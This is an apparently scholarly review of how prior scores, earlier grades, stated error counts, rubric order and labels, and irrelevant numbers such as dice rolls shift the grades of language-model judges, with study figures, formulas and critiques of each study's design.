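If an earlier score pulls the judge's new score towards it, a prior score of 1.0 should lower the new score more than a 3.9 does. Kapetanovic and colleagues tested this with prior scores of 1.0, 2.0, 3.0 and 3.9 on a creative-writing answer to which GPT-4.1 had reacted strongly. The average score was 5.00 with no metadata, 4.80 with the revision notice and 4.36 with a prior score.

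With no metadata, most of the probability for the first digit of the score was on "5". Adding any of the four prior scores to the prompt moved nearly all of the probability to "4". Each extra point of prior score changed the probability of a "4" by only about 0.0002, so any low prior score seems to have about the same effect.

The probe rules out only a dose response large enough to change the first digit, though. GPT-4.1's scores averaged 4.36 and always began with 4, so it was giving scores with decimals, such as 4.2 or 4.5. A rise from 4.1 after a prior score of 1.0 to 4.6 after a 3.9 would be a clear dose response, but the first digit would still be 4.

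The same test on three Llama models provides little further evidence. The 3B model's score fell by 0.12 and its digit probabilities changed slightly, while the two larger models hardly responded. Their lack of a dose response is not evidence of a switch, because a model that ignores the prior score altogether would also show none.

GPT-4.1 did show a dose response on a different text, a summary. Its average score was 4.245 with no metadata and 3.817 across the same four prior scores, and each extra point of prior score raised its grade by 0.267. (These figures come from the baseline of a test of two remedies, a warning and step-by-step reasoning, neither of which reduced the average drop.) A line with that slope runs from about 3.4 after a prior score of 1.0 to about 4.2 after a 3.9, so a prior score just under the threshold barely lowered the summary's grade.

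This is close to what a weighted average would give. If GPT-4.1 had given the prior score a weight of 0.267 and its own reading the rest, its average grade would have been

0.733 × 4.245 + 0.267 × 2.475 ≈ 3.77

where 2.475 is the mean of the four prior scores. The actual average was 3.82. A weight of about a quarter would be right for a genuine score of the same draft if the earlier evaluator's errors had nearly three times the variance of the judge's own.

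The difference between a switch and a sliding scale matters a good deal inside a loop. If an answer deserves a 4.3 and the judge subtracts 0.4 whenever the prompt contains a failing score, the answer gets 3.9 and fails. That 3.9 then goes into the next prompt, so the answer gets 3.9 again in every later round. On the sliding scale, the summary would score about 3.4 after a prior score of 1.0, then about 4.1 after that 3.4, so it would pass one round late. Results from one text each aren't enough for a developer to determine which kind of loop they have.

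### Wrong labels in a compliance system

Kapetanovic and colleagues also had data with known right answers, which let them measure real grading errors, a more worrying problem than shifts on a scale. The 441 samples came from a system that checks messaging campaigns, and people had labelled each one compliant, drifting or prohibited. An older classifier based on Llama 3 8B had matched those labels on just under half of the samples. GPT-4.1 then judged the samples again.

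GPT-4.1 corrected 48 of the classifier's 222 errors (21.6 percent) when the prompt had no metadata, but only 25 (11.3 percent) when it included the classifier's wrong label. The revision notice alone did not lower the rate (23.0 percent). Even without seeing the classifier's label, GPT-4.1 gave the same wrong label to 65.8 percent of these samples, and the share rose to 81.5 percent when it saw the label.

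For the 219 samples that the classifier had labeled correctly, the team picked one of the two wrong labels at random and presented it as the earlier verdict. GPT-4.1's accuracy on these samples fell from 76.3 to 68.5 percent. Of the 167 samples it had judged correctly without metadata, it gave 17 (10.18 percent) the same wrong label that the team had presented.

These results show that an earlier verdict can cause errors as well as shift scores. They also suggest that words can have this effect as well as numbers, since "drifting" is not a quantity that could pull an estimate up or down. GPT-4.1 seems to have used the earlier verdict as evidence or deferred to it.

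But neither group of samples showed GPT-4.1 a correct earlier label. A real pipeline with this classifier would show one about half the time, and some of those labels would presumably help, because GPT-4.1 on its own misjudged nearly a quarter of the cases the classifier got right. The experiment measures only the harm from wrong labels, so showing all the labels could do less harm overall, or even help if the classifier were better.

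### What the low scores leave open

The main experiment shows that an earlier evaluation in the prompt affects the scores these judges give. But the prompt presented the random scores as genuine, so the experiment cannot show whether the judges would also respond to a number they had reason to ignore.

A bigger gap is that every prior score was a failing one. Nearly every shift was downwards, which fits both a pull towards the number and a general penalty for work that has already failed. A prior score of 4.9 on an answer worth 4.2 would help to separate the two, because a pull should raise the grade.

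The prompt with the prior score also added an attempt number and laid out the metadata differently from the revision notice. A judge might mark down a fourth attempt regardless of its earlier scores. Kapetanovic and colleagues attribute their result to the whole block of metadata. Isolating the number's effect would require a matching prompt with an irrelevant number in the same place.

The upper limit of the scale can't account for the whole drop in scores. Answers that already score near 5 have little room to move except down, so the team checked the 60 pairs of judge and answer whose average without metadata was between 3.0 and 4.5. Scores fell in 50 of them, and the average drop over all 60 was 0.23.

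Developers now use newer judges than the eight in this experiment. The five judges in *GIM* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that combine several cognitive skills, include Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) uses GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The eight older models differed so much from one another that their figures may not carry over to newer ones.

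### From one criterion to the next

The concern about earlier scores predates the work on revision loops. In *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024) had GPT-4 score news summaries on four criteria in a single output, starting with coherence (how well the sentences fit together) and then consistency (whether the summary agrees with the article). A well-written summary can easily be false, and human scores for these two criteria had a correlation of only 0.315. GPT-4's scores had a correlation of 0.979, so its consistency score added little information to its coherence score.

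Stureborg and colleagues call this anchoring. It could also be a halo effect, in which a general impression of the summary affects every score and the earlier number has no effect. Their second test slightly favours anchoring. They changed where coherence came in the order of criteria and measured how well GPT-3.5 Turbo's coherence scores agreed with those of experts. The rank correlation was 0.400 when coherence came first, 0.391 when it came second, 0.359 third and 0.368 fourth. A general impression should not depend on the order of the criteria, so the decline suggests that the scores already written had an effect. But the decline is small, and this test used a different model.

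*Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) compared grading each criterion separately with grading them all together. Qwen3-32B judged medical conversations against a checklist of up to ten criteria. The two methods gave the same verdict on individual criteria in 89 percent of cases, but their whole checklists matched for only 36 percent of conversations. The second figure is lower mostly because one changed verdict is enough to make two checklists differ. Random variation explains little of the disagreement between methods, since repeated runs agreed at least 98 percent of the time. On another dataset, with three criteria scored from 1 to 5, only 70 percent of the scores matched.

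That comparison changes two things at once, because the judge sees both the other criteria and its own verdicts on them. It shows that criteria interfere with one another, but not that the earlier verdicts cause the interference.

It is also doubtful whether judges are worse than people in this respect. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured halo in judges and human raters who scored the same essay traits. On two sets of essays, no judge showed more halo than the more halo-prone of the two human raters. The measure also depends on who is included in the analysis. The same human raters had values from 0.00 to 0.26 when the analysis included only humans, and from 0.36 to 0.59 when it included the judges. GPT-4's striking correlation of 0.979 comes from one model and one prompt, so it is a poor guide to how judges in general compare with people.

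*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* avoids this risk in its main runs by scoring one criterion per call, partly because of Stureborg's result.

### From one answer to the next

When the earlier grades belong to other answers, the effect can reverse. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased*, asked models to grade a batch of passages from 0 to 3 for relevance to a search query. The passages of interest all had a true relevance of 2 and came after four or eight passages that were either irrelevant or highly relevant.

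GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 13B gave later passages lower grades when the earlier ones were highly relevant than when they were irrelevant. On a query about the life cycle of fleas, GPT-4 gave the later passages an average grade of 2.11 after eight irrelevant passages and 1.01 after eight highly relevant ones. This is called threshold priming, because the early items seem to set the standard for the rest. An earlier study had found it in human assessors. The exception was Llama 2 70B, which followed the pattern in the shortest batches but gave slightly higher grades after highly relevant passages in the longest.

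So judges tend to give an answer a lower grade when they see an earlier low score for it, but a higher grade when they see a weak answer next to it. That makes some sense, since the earlier score is evidence about the answer, while the neighbour is something to compare it with. It is therefore misleading to call all the effects of earlier grades "anchoring".

In a follow-up study, *Mitigating the Threshold Priming Effect in Large Language Model-Based Relevance Judgments*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce threshold priming by telling models to imitate people with ten different personality traits. An agreeable persona reduced the effect in all eight set-ups for both Llama 3 models and in none of the eight for GPT-3.5 Turbo. No persona worked across all models and set-ups, and the study did not test whether the grades became more accurate.

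In these experiments the early passages changed along with their grades, so either could have caused the shift. Xie and Alanwar separated the two effects. They first had five models with 4 to 9 billion parameters grade 2,000 social media comments for harm and 2,000 short student answers for correctness, in random batches of 25. Putting the same items into new random batches changed 11 to 22 percent of decisions, while trivial changes, such as renaming the items or rewording the instruction, changed at most 8.4 percent. One model graded a correct student answer CORRECT on its own, PARTIAL in two batches and CORRECT in a third, with high confidence each time.

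They then stopped the model just before it wrote a particular grade and replaced the grades it had already written with grades from a batch of other items, leaving the texts unchanged. This changed 7 to 23 percent of decisions. Replacing the neighbouring texts and keeping the grades had a similar effect, changing 9 to 26 percent.

This is the best evidence that a judge's own earlier grades affect its later ones. However, the swapped grades no longer fit the texts above them, and that mismatch may itself affect the later grades. A count of changed decisions also doesn't show whether the later grades move toward the earlier ones or away from them.

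The effect is also easy to miss because overall agreement with human labels hardly changed between single and batch grading. The errors that batching removed roughly balanced the ones it added. Batching did much less harm on an easier task, predicting star ratings from reviews, where a new batch changed 3 to 4 percent of decisions. Four larger models, with 14 to 32 billion parameters, changed 6 to 15 percent of their decisions on the two harder tasks.

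Earlier judgments in a long chat can cause the same problem. *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) tested twelve models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, on yes-or-no judgments made either in a fresh chat or after 5 to 50 earlier judgments. The model's usual answer changed in 15 percent of cases overall and in 29 percent of code reviews, which asked whether code was ready for production. Five earlier judgments had about as much effect as fifty. Answers shifted about twice as much on items where the model's answers already varied as on items where it always gave the same answer.

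The changed verdicts are good evidence that history matters, but they don't establish a drift towards "no". Temkit concludes that any history, even one with equal numbers of "yes" and "no", makes models more likely to say "no". But by the paper's definition of its bias score, the reported averages mean that "no" became less common. In a separate test on code review, GPT-4.1 Nano and Llama 3.2 3B both gave "Yes" a higher probability whether the history was mostly negative or mostly positive.

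When a language model grades a class's reports in one chat, one student's report could affect another's grade. In *Impacts of Histories and Models on LLM Grading*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) had Grok 4.1 Fast grade 50 reports from a graduate software engineering course separately, then in one continuous chat in alphabetical order and another in reverse order. The grades in both chats differed significantly from the separate ones. Weak work also seemed harder to spot in the chats. Of the reports that human graders had given a B or less, 42 percent were in Grok's bottom fifth when it graded separately, compared with 33 and 25 percent in the two chats. These percentages are consistent with a total of 12 weak reports, which would make the difference only one or two students.

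## Stated error counts, scale labels and number preferences

Some numbers in a judge's prompt are part of the grading instructions, such as a stated count of the errors in an answer, the labels on a rubric's levels, or the score attached to an example answer. Like leftover prior scores, these numbers can shift grades. A model's tendency to produce certain digits whatever it is grading can also shift them.

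### Telling a model how many errors to find

Yang (2026), in *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, tested stated error counts with a benchmark called ErrorBench. It consists of 123 four-sentence passages from essays by learners of English. A human annotator had marked between 3 and 7 grammatical errors in each. Six models listed the errors they found in every passage and then gave a total, under five different prompts:

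- **No number:** the prompt asked whether the text had any errors.
- **Errors exist:** the prompt stated that the text contained errors, without saying how many.
- **True count:** the prompt stated the exact number of errors.
- **High count:** the stated number was two too high.
- **Low count:** the stated number was two too low.

The high and low counts always differed by four, so a model that repeated them would report totals four apart. The table gives the average reported total minus the true number of errors.

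| Model | No number | High count | Low count | Shift between high and low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +1.24 | +2.00 | −1.74 | 3.74 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +0.16 | +1.98 | −1.63 | 3.61 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +2.86 | +1.85 | −1.68 | 3.54 |
| GPT-5.4 | +7.27 | +2.00 | −1.28 | 3.28 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −2.15 | −2.40 | −2.61 | 0.21 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | −2.75 | −2.89 | −3.03 | 0.14 |

The anchoring index is the shift divided by four. It is between 0.82 and 0.94 for the GPT and Claude models, about twice the usual human value. It is about 0.05 and 0.04 for the Gemini models.

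With no number in the prompt, GPT-5.4 listed about seven errors too many per passage. Stating a count that was two too high therefore *lowered* its total by more than five, and it listed exactly the stated number for all 123 passages. Models followed the low count a little less closely, as the GPT and Claude models sometimes listed more errors than the prompt stated. Telling the models only that errors existed changed their average totals by less than one.

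Some real evaluations put such numbers in their prompts. Yang's example is MEDIQA-CORR 2024, a competition in finding medical errors in clinical notes. Each note contained one error or none, and the organisers included that fact in the prompt for their GPT-4 baseline.

### A better count without better corrections

Telling a model the true number of errors should help if it makes the model look harder for errors it missed. It will also improve the model's score if the score depends on the count, even when the model finds no new errors. Yang measured the two effects separately.

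The count-based score, Count-F1, compares the number of errors a model reports, *n*, with the true number, *N*:

Count-F1 = 2 × min(*n*, *N*) / (*n* + *N*)

It equals 1 whenever *n* = *N*. The formula does not depend on which errors the model listed, so a model that lists four false alarms in a passage with four real errors gets a perfect score.

In one extreme case, an inflated error count in the prompt doubled GPT-4o's Count-F1 without helping it find more of the real errors. The annotator had marked four errors in the passage: "problem" should be "problems", "theirselves" should be "themselves", "lowly" should be "badly", and a "this" was missing. With no number in the prompt, GPT-4o reported only "theirselves". When the prompt stated that there were six errors, it reported six: "theirselves" again, four unwanted spaces before punctuation marks, and a faulty article before "depression".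 It still missed the other three real errors, but its Count-F1 rose from 2 × 1 / (1 + 4) = 0.4 to 2 × 4 / (6 + 4) = 0.8.

Yang describes the spaces as nonexistent, but they may have been real. Claude Haiku 4.5 also reported spacing problems in a different passage, with no number in its prompt, and the dataset is often distributed with spaces around punctuation. However, GPT-4o did not mention the spaces until its prompt gave an error count of six.

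To measure the quality of the corrections, Yang ran a second version of the experiment on 83 of the passages, with the models also writing out the corrected text. Software extracted each edit and compared it with the edits of two human annotators. The score, F0.5, combines the share of a model's edits that were right with the share of the needed edits that it made, giving more weight to the first.

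Giving the true count instead of no number raised Count-F1 by 0.22 on average, but the edit score by only 0.04. GPT-5.4's Count-F1 rose from 0.584 to 1.000, while its edit score rose from 0.479 to 0.546. The two scores are on different scales, so a gain of 0.1 on one isn't equivalent to 0.1 on the other. Still, Count-F1 rose clearly more than the edit score for five of the six models, and the difference was in the same direction, but less clear, for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

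Even the small gain in edit quality may have little to do with the number being true. In the main experiment, Yang also scored how well each model's list of errors overlapped with the annotator's. All six models did best with the low count, which was false. A model that has to list fewer errors presumably keeps the ones it is surest of, and this score penalises false alarms more than omissions. (The low count had no such consistent advantage in the corrected-text version.)

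### Obedience, and two models that undercount

The models may have treated the stated count as an instruction. This seems more likely than bias because the GPT and Claude models gave exactly the high count in 93 to 100 percent of their responses.

Yang says that the design cannot separate anchoring from instruction following or imitation. It would help to test prompts that attribute the number to a slot machine or include a warning that it might be wrong. A wider range of numbers would also help, because a model that reports six errors might not report forty.

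The Gemini models reported only about two or three errors per passage under every prompt, when the average passage had almost five. This consistency doesn't establish that they are robust, because a model that always answered "two" would have an anchoring index of exactly zero and still be useless as a proofreader.

The Gemini models also seem to have responded to the number in the corrected-text version. Stating the true count raised Count-F1 from 0.678 to 0.906 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 0.828 to 0.929 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their totals probably moved towards the stated count, but a missing total scores zero, so having fewer of them would also raise the average. The two models left out the corrected text in a quarter to four-fifths of their responses, depending on the prompt, so their edit scores are hard to interpret. Yang also reached all six models through a third-party proxy and could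 not verify which model had answered.

### The order and labels of a rubric

Li and colleagues tested whether scores change when a rubric's levels are reordered or relabelled without changing what they mean, such as by listing them from 5 to 1 instead of 1 to 5, or labelling them E to A. They had GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3-32B, Qwen3-8B and Mistral Small 24B grade 5,421 responses from four benchmarks at temperature 0. They listed the levels in ascending, descending or random order, and labelled them with ordinary digits, letters or Roman numerals. They then measured how well the judge's scores agreed with human scores, or with GPT-4.1's scores where no human scores existed.

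For the stronger judges, the differences were small. On the largest benchmark, GPT-4o's rank correlation with human scores was 0.569 with the usual rubric, 0.585 with the levels in descending order, 0.564 with letters and 0.575 with Roman numerals. Qwen3-8B was much less stable. On a benchmark of 320 responses, its correlation with GPT-4.1's scores fell from 0.664 to 0.550 with the levels in descending order and to 0.514 with them in random order. On the same benchmark, both changes raised DeepSeek-V3's correlation, from 0.431 to about 0.50.

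These correlations measure whether a judge still ranks answers in roughly the right order. They would not change if every score rose by a point, though such a rise could matter a good deal to a workflow with an acceptance threshold.

Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, suggest that the order matters because picking a level from a rubric is a multiple-choice question, and language models often favour an option for its place in the list. To measure this, they graded each answer with ten versions of a five-level rubric. Each level came first in two versions, one running upwards and one downwards, so every score appeared exactly twice in every position. A judge that ignored position would choose each position 20 percent of the time.

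On news summaries, Gemma 3 27B chose the last level in the list 31.4 percent of the time and the first only 11.5 percent. GPT-OSS-20B chose the first 27.8 percent of the time and the last 16.8 percent. The larger GPT-OSS-120B chose each level close to 20 percent of the time. The direction of the preference depends on the judge, so no single order is best for all of them. This fits the mixed results Li's team found.

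Xu and colleagues also checked whether the order could change which answer wins. They ranked four answers to each prompt using the standard order, then using the average over all ten orders. The top answer changed on 15 to 41 percent of prompts. It changed on 21 to 38 percent even for GPT-OSS-120B, which had almost no preference for any position. Some of these changes probably come from breaking ties. At temperature 0, repeating the standard rubric gives nearly the same whole number each time, so several answers can easily tie for first place, while an average over ten orders will usually separate them. The figures are therefore better evidence that the winner often changes easily than that the wrong answer won.

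Averaging over different orders, which can be random, helps judges with strong position preferences agree better with humans. Averaging over three random orders gave roughly two-thirds of the benefit of averaging over ten. Telling the judge to ignore the order had almost no effect. Adding two worked reference points, one at each end of the scale, reduced the position preference by about a third.

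The order of the criteria also affects scores, and shuffling the levels does not correct for this. When a prompt asked for scores on several criteria at once, moving a criterion to a different place in the list changed its average score by up to 0.80 points on a five-point scale. The judge writes the scores in that order, so some of this change may come from the scores it has already written.

### Reference answers with a score attached

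Li and colleagues also tested reference answers worth fewer than 5 points. One of their benchmarks, FLASK, had only full-mark references, so they used GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o to produce answers deserving 1, 2, 3 and 4 points. One model wrote each answer and the other scored it against the rubric, repeating the process until the score matched the intended one.

The effect was larger and more regular than for rubric order or labels. With a reference worth 1 to 4 points, DeepSeek-V3 and both Qwen models tended to give scores close to the reference's score. A 5-point reference did not raise scores in the same way. DeepSeek-V3 gave more than half of the responses a 5 when it had no reference, and it gave lower scores with a 5-point reference, perhaps because the reference provided an example of a 5.

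Agreement with human scores generally improved as the reference's score rose. For GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Mistral Small, most references gave better agreement than no reference. For the two Qwen models, only references scored 4 or 5 helped, and the worst ones lowered Qwen3-8B's correlation with human scores by nearly 0.2. Li and colleagues recommend using only full-mark references, which seems sensible.

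It is less clear that the number caused the effect. A 2-point reference is a worse answer than a 5-point one, so the text changed along with the score. A judge given a poor answer under the heading "reference answer" might well compare everything with it, whatever its score. Li and colleagues did not test the same text with different scores, which would show how much the number contributes.

### Numbers that models produce too often

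Judges also give some scores more often than the answers warrant. This differs from anchoring because it happens even when the prompt contains no number beyond the scale itself. Comparing scores for the same answers with and without an anchor should cancel most of it out. But it still affects how much an anchor can shift the scores, since a weak pull up or down may not show if a judge gives almost every answer an 8.

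In *Exploring the Effects of Alignment on Numerical Bias in Large Language Models*, Sato, Kim and colleagues (2026) traced this numerical bias to the later stages of training, which teach a model to follow instructions and match human preferences. They had four small models rate translations from 0 to 9 before and after this training. The scores were spread out before it but clustered heavily around 8 afterwards, even though human scores were distributed quite differently for different language pairs.

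They measured the clustering with kurtosis, which is high when most values sit in a narrow peak. For English-to-German translations, the human scores had a kurtosis of 1.48. In an extreme case, Gemma 7B's went from 0.27 before the extra training to 128 after it, and the correlation between its scores and human ones fell from 0.33 to 0.08. Models with the extra training were usually better judges despite their clustering, probably because those without it barely followed the instructions. The clustering was much weaker for translations from Nepali and Sinhala.

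The digits on a scale can affect a model's ratings more than the levels they stand for. Fujinuma (2025), in *Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had models rate the coherence of summaries on a five-point scale numbered 0–4, 1–5, 2–6 or 3–7. Qwen2.5 7B favoured the digit 2 both on the 0–4 scale, where it is the middle score, and on the 2–6 scale, where it is the worst. For Qwen2.5 14B, the correlation with human ratings was 0.468 on the 1–5 scale and 0.313 on the 2–6 scale. Llama 3.1 8B's correlation with human ratings was highest on the 3–7 scale, at 0.426, compared with 0.309 on the 1–5 scale.

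Fujinuma's remedy uses a smaller model from the same family, since the two tend to be biased toward the same digits. For each possible score, it subtracts a multiple of the smaller model's log probability from the larger model's, so that the shared bias partly cancels. This raised Qwen2.5 14B's average correlation over the four scales from 0.392 to 0.438.

Changing the scale is simpler. It worked better than the other remedies Sato and colleagues tried, raising the temperature and recalibrating the scores, but the best scale differed between models and tasks. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared six judges with twelve human raters on 150 items. Overall agreement was highest on a 0–5 scale and lowest on 0–10, with 0–100 in between. All the raters could use fractions, so the higher agreement on the 0–5 scale was not merely due to its being coarser.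 The best scale again varied by benchmark.

### Asking for random numbers

Asato, Shirai and Kertkeidkachorn (2026), in *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation*, measure a model's number preferences by asking it for a random number on the grading scale, with no answers to grade. A model with no preferences would give each of the six scores from 0 to 5 a probability of 1/6, so a model favours any score to which it gives a higher probability.

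Wording could affect the result, so the team started with 100 paraphrases of the request for a random number, kept the ten that were most predictable to the model, and averaged the digit probabilities. Using all 100 made little difference. Llama 3.1 8B and Prometheus 7B, a model trained for judging, favoured the highest number. Gemma 2 9B favoured both ends of the scale, while Qwen2.5 14B and Mistral 7B often produced a 1. The preferences changed with the range of the scale. They also changed when the grading instructions came before the request, so the team tested a plain version of the method and a task-specific one.

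The correction for each score *y* is

*B(y)* = log *U(y)* − log *P*random*(y)*

where *U(y)* is the equal probability that each score ought to have and *P*random*(y)* is the probability the model gave it. When the model grades a real answer, the method adds λ × *B(y)* to its raw value for each digit before converting these values into probabilities. The strength λ is a number between 0.1 and 1 that works well on a sample of answers with human scores. In effect, this multiplies each score's probability by (*U* / *P*random)^λ and then rescales the results to add up to 1.

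Suppose a judge on a 0–5 scale gives an answer a 5 with probability 0.6 and a 4 with probability 0.4, for an average of 4.6. When asked for random numbers, it outputs 5 half the time and 4 a tenth of the time. With λ = 1, the weight of 5 becomes 0.6 × (1/6) / 0.5 = 0.20, and the weight of 4 becomes 0.4 × (1/6) / 0.1 ≈ 0.67. After rescaling, the probabilities are about 0.23 and 0.77, and the corrected score is about 4.23.

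The team tested the method with these five judges on four tasks. The table shows the average rank correlation with human scores. It includes contextual calibration, an older method that measures a model's preferences by giving it an empty input such as "N/A" to grade.

| Task | No correction | Random numbers, plain | Random numbers, task-specific | Contextual calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of two sentences | 0.619 | 0.650 | 0.715 | 0.681 |
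| Relatedness of two sentences | 0.563 | 0.581 | 0.617 | 0.628 |
| Coherence of summaries | 0.344 | 0.350 | 0.380 | 0.368 |
| Helpfulness of model answers | 0.130 | 0.144 | 0.138 | 0.156 |

The task-specific version did better than using no correction in every row, and it cut the average squared error on summaries from 2.15 to 1.02. Most of the gain on sentence similarity comes from one judge, Llama, whose correlation rose from 0.075 to 0.470. The average for the other four judges rose from about 0.755 to 0.776. Contextual calibration did slightly better than the task-specific version on two of the four tasks.

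The weakest result was on helpfulness, the task most like grading another model's answers. Asato and colleagues found that four of the five judges gave most answers a 3 out of 4, while the most common human score was 4. But the judges rarely chose 3 when asked for a random number, so the correction, which boosts rarely chosen digits, made a score of 3 even more likely. A judge can evidently give too many 3s for reasons other than a preference for the digit, such as reluctance to award full marks, and a test based on random numbers can't detect those reasons. Allowing λ values up to 10 raised the correlation on this task only from 0.138 to 0.153, and lowered it on summaries from 0.380 to 0.314.

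## Openly irrelevant numbers, and whether models follow the human pattern

There is some reason for a judge to use earlier scores, stated error counts and rubric labels, because they look like they might be relevant to the grade, but there is none for it to use a dice roll. People usually anchor on a random number if they have to compare it with the answer, but hardly at all if they only see it. If models follow the same pattern, a ticket ID in a judge's prompt should have little effect on the grade. Results so far differ enormously between models.

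### A dice roll before a prison sentence

*Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues, 2026) adapts the German dice experiment for Jev, a decision model from TypeSafe AI. A decision model receives a situation and a list of possible answers, and returns a probability for each answer rather than text, so other software can use the output directly. Each prompt gave the sum of two dice in one sentence and then described the same shoplifting case. Jev rated how many months the shoplifter should be sentenced to, on a scale from 3 to 9.

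The team collected 500 responses for each sum from 2 to 12 and used the probabilities to calculate an average sentence, much as a developer can average a judge's possible scores. The average was 6.248 months when the sum was 3 and 6.550 months when it was 9, a difference of 0.302 months (95 percent confidence interval 0.287 to 0.318), or about nine days.

Spread over the six points between 3 and 9, that comes to 0.05 months per point. The German lawyers' sentences rose by 0.42 months per point between the same two sums, about eight times as much. Jev's slope also depends on which sums one compares:

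| Dice sums | Jev's average sentences (months) | Change per point |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | 6.338 and 6.248 | −0.090 |
| 3 and 9 | 6.248 and 6.550 | +0.050 |
| 9 and 12 | 6.550 and 6.811 | +0.087 |
| 2 and 12 | 6.338 and 6.811 | +0.047 |

Jev's average sentence fell as the sum went from 2 to 4, and generally rose from 5 onwards. The sentences therefore didn't simply move towards the number, because a 2 would then have given the shortest one. More than half of the overall rise came between 9 and 12, even though 10, 11 and 12 are too high to be answers on the scale.

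The comparison with the lawyers may make Jev look more resistant than it is. The lawyers' dice set the prosecutor's demand, so the lawyers had to consider the number as a possible sentence. Jev's prompt only mentioned the dice, so their sum was incidental, like the number on the football player's shirt. Large replications found roughly no effect of such numbers on people, so even 0.05 months per point is more than one would expect. But nobody seems to have given people Jev's exact prompt, and a dice sum stated just before the question is harder to overlook than a number on a shirt.

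Jev was also very uncertain about which sentence to give. Its confidence score is near zero when its probabilities are spread almost evenly across the options. The average confidence was never higher than 17.6 percent, and it fell to 0.8 percent after a 12. An even spread over a scale from 3 to 9 averages 6 months, so uncertainty keeps the averages near the middle and limits how far a number can move them. Imperatrice and colleagues caution that the size of the effect depends on the options available, and TypeSafe warns in its documentation against reading exact values between the levels of a scale. The upward shift between 3 and 9 is therefore better supported than the claim that lawyers anchor eight times as strongly.

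The narrow confidence interval comes from repeating one prompt about one case, so it doesn't show how much the effect would vary across cases. All 5,500 responses also followed a dice sum, so the experiment can't show whether merely mentioning dice made the sentences longer or shorter.

A shift of 0.302 months is 5 percent of the scale's six-month range. In another of the team's tests, Jev recommended prices for a car buyer on a scale covering $2,145. When the prompt stated the buyer's ethnicity, the average prices for Black and White buyers differed by $12.30, or 0.6 percent of that range. The dice had the larger effect relative to the scale, though the tasks are too different for a strict comparison.

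Small shifts can still matter where software applies a threshold. In an example from Imperatrice and colleagues, a customer service system handles a request automatically only if the probability is at least 80 percent, so a drop from 83 to 77 percent sends the request to a human.

### 2,430 ways to run one experiment

The anchoring effect measured in Jev depends on which dice sums are compared. Testing only sums of 2 and 4 would have shown reverse anchoring, and testing only 9 and 12 would have shown a slope nearly twice as steep as the one between 3 and 9. Imperatrice and colleagues reduced the risk of a misleading choice of sums by publishing the results for all eleven and by using the original study's two sums for the comparison with people.

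In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Michelle Vaccaro examined how far choices like these can change the conclusion about anchoring in language models. She ran every combination of six choices:

9 models × 3 system prompts × 3 anchor distances × 3 delivery methods × 5 questions × 2 rules for outliers = 2,430

The models came from the Gemini, OpenAI and Llama families. The system prompt gave the model a human-like persona, an incentive, or neither. The number appeared in a comparison question, within the prompt's other material, or as an incidental number.

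Vaccaro calculated an anchoring index for each combination. Some were negative, meaning the estimates moved in the opposite direction to the anchors. Others were around zero, and some were above 1, well beyond the 0.3 to 0.6 that she gives as typical of people. Someone who reported only part of these results could therefore claim that language models anchor strongly, don't anchor at all, or anchor in reverse.

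Selective reporting can mislead readers without any invented data. Suppose a researcher tests all nine models and finds anchoring in three of them. A paper that describes only those three can truthfully report anchoring in every model it covers, and readers will think the effect is robust because the models agree. Another researcher could report no anchoring by writing up three models that the anchor didn't affect. There are 84 ways to choose three models from nine, and changing the prompt or the question would add more options.

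Chance supplies further results to choose from. If a model did not anchor at all and someone ran 20 independent tests at the usual 5 percent significance level, the probability of at least one significant result would be

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

With a two-sided test, about half of these false alarms would look like reverse anchoring. Running another configuration takes seconds and costs pennies, so a researcher can easily try 20 without thinking of it as a search for the desired result.

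The range of results doesn't show what is typical, because one odd combination could set either end of it. Half of the combinations differ from the other half only in how they treat outliers, so the 2,430 results are not independent. Vaccaro presents the results as an illustration and takes no position on whether anchoring in language models is real.

Of the six choices, the delivery method is the most relevant to the comparison with people, because comparison questions shift people's answers and incidental numbers don't. Each of the three methods accounts for 810 of the combinations, but the appendix gives only the overall range, not a separate average for each method. The range shows that the set-up matters, but not whether models respond more to a comparison question than to an incidental number. The data are public, so another researcher could work this out.

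### The same number from a random generator or a reliable source

Another way to test for the human pattern is to keep the number fixed and change where it supposedly came from. An-Sheng Jhang did this in late 2026 in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*. The main test had 50 factual questions, 30 from the SynAnchors dataset by Huang and colleagues and 20 written for the experiment. Each question appeared without a number, with a number the prompt attributed to an unrelated random-number generator, and with the same number attributed to a reliable reference source. The random-number version also asked whether the true value was higher or lower than that number.

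The high anchor was 1.5 times the true value and the low anchor was the true value divided by 1.5. If the true value is 120, the anchors are 180 and 80, which are 60 and 40 away from it. On a logarithmic scale the two distances are equal, which suits the logarithmic version of the anchoring index that Jhang uses.

The denominator is ln(2.25) ≈ 0.81 for every question, apart from differences caused by rounding the anchors. A question with an answer in the millions therefore counts as much as one with an answer of 12.

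With random numbers, and when the model gave a single answer, Qwen3-8B had an average index of about 0.946. Its estimates after the high anchor were typically 2.15 times its estimates after the low one, when the anchors themselves were 2.25 times apart. It more or less repeated a number that the prompt had attributed to a random-number generator. The index for gpt-oss-120b was only 0.039, which corresponds to a gap of about 3 percent. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 also had small indices. (These figures can change a lot when the prompt asks for several estimates instead of one.)

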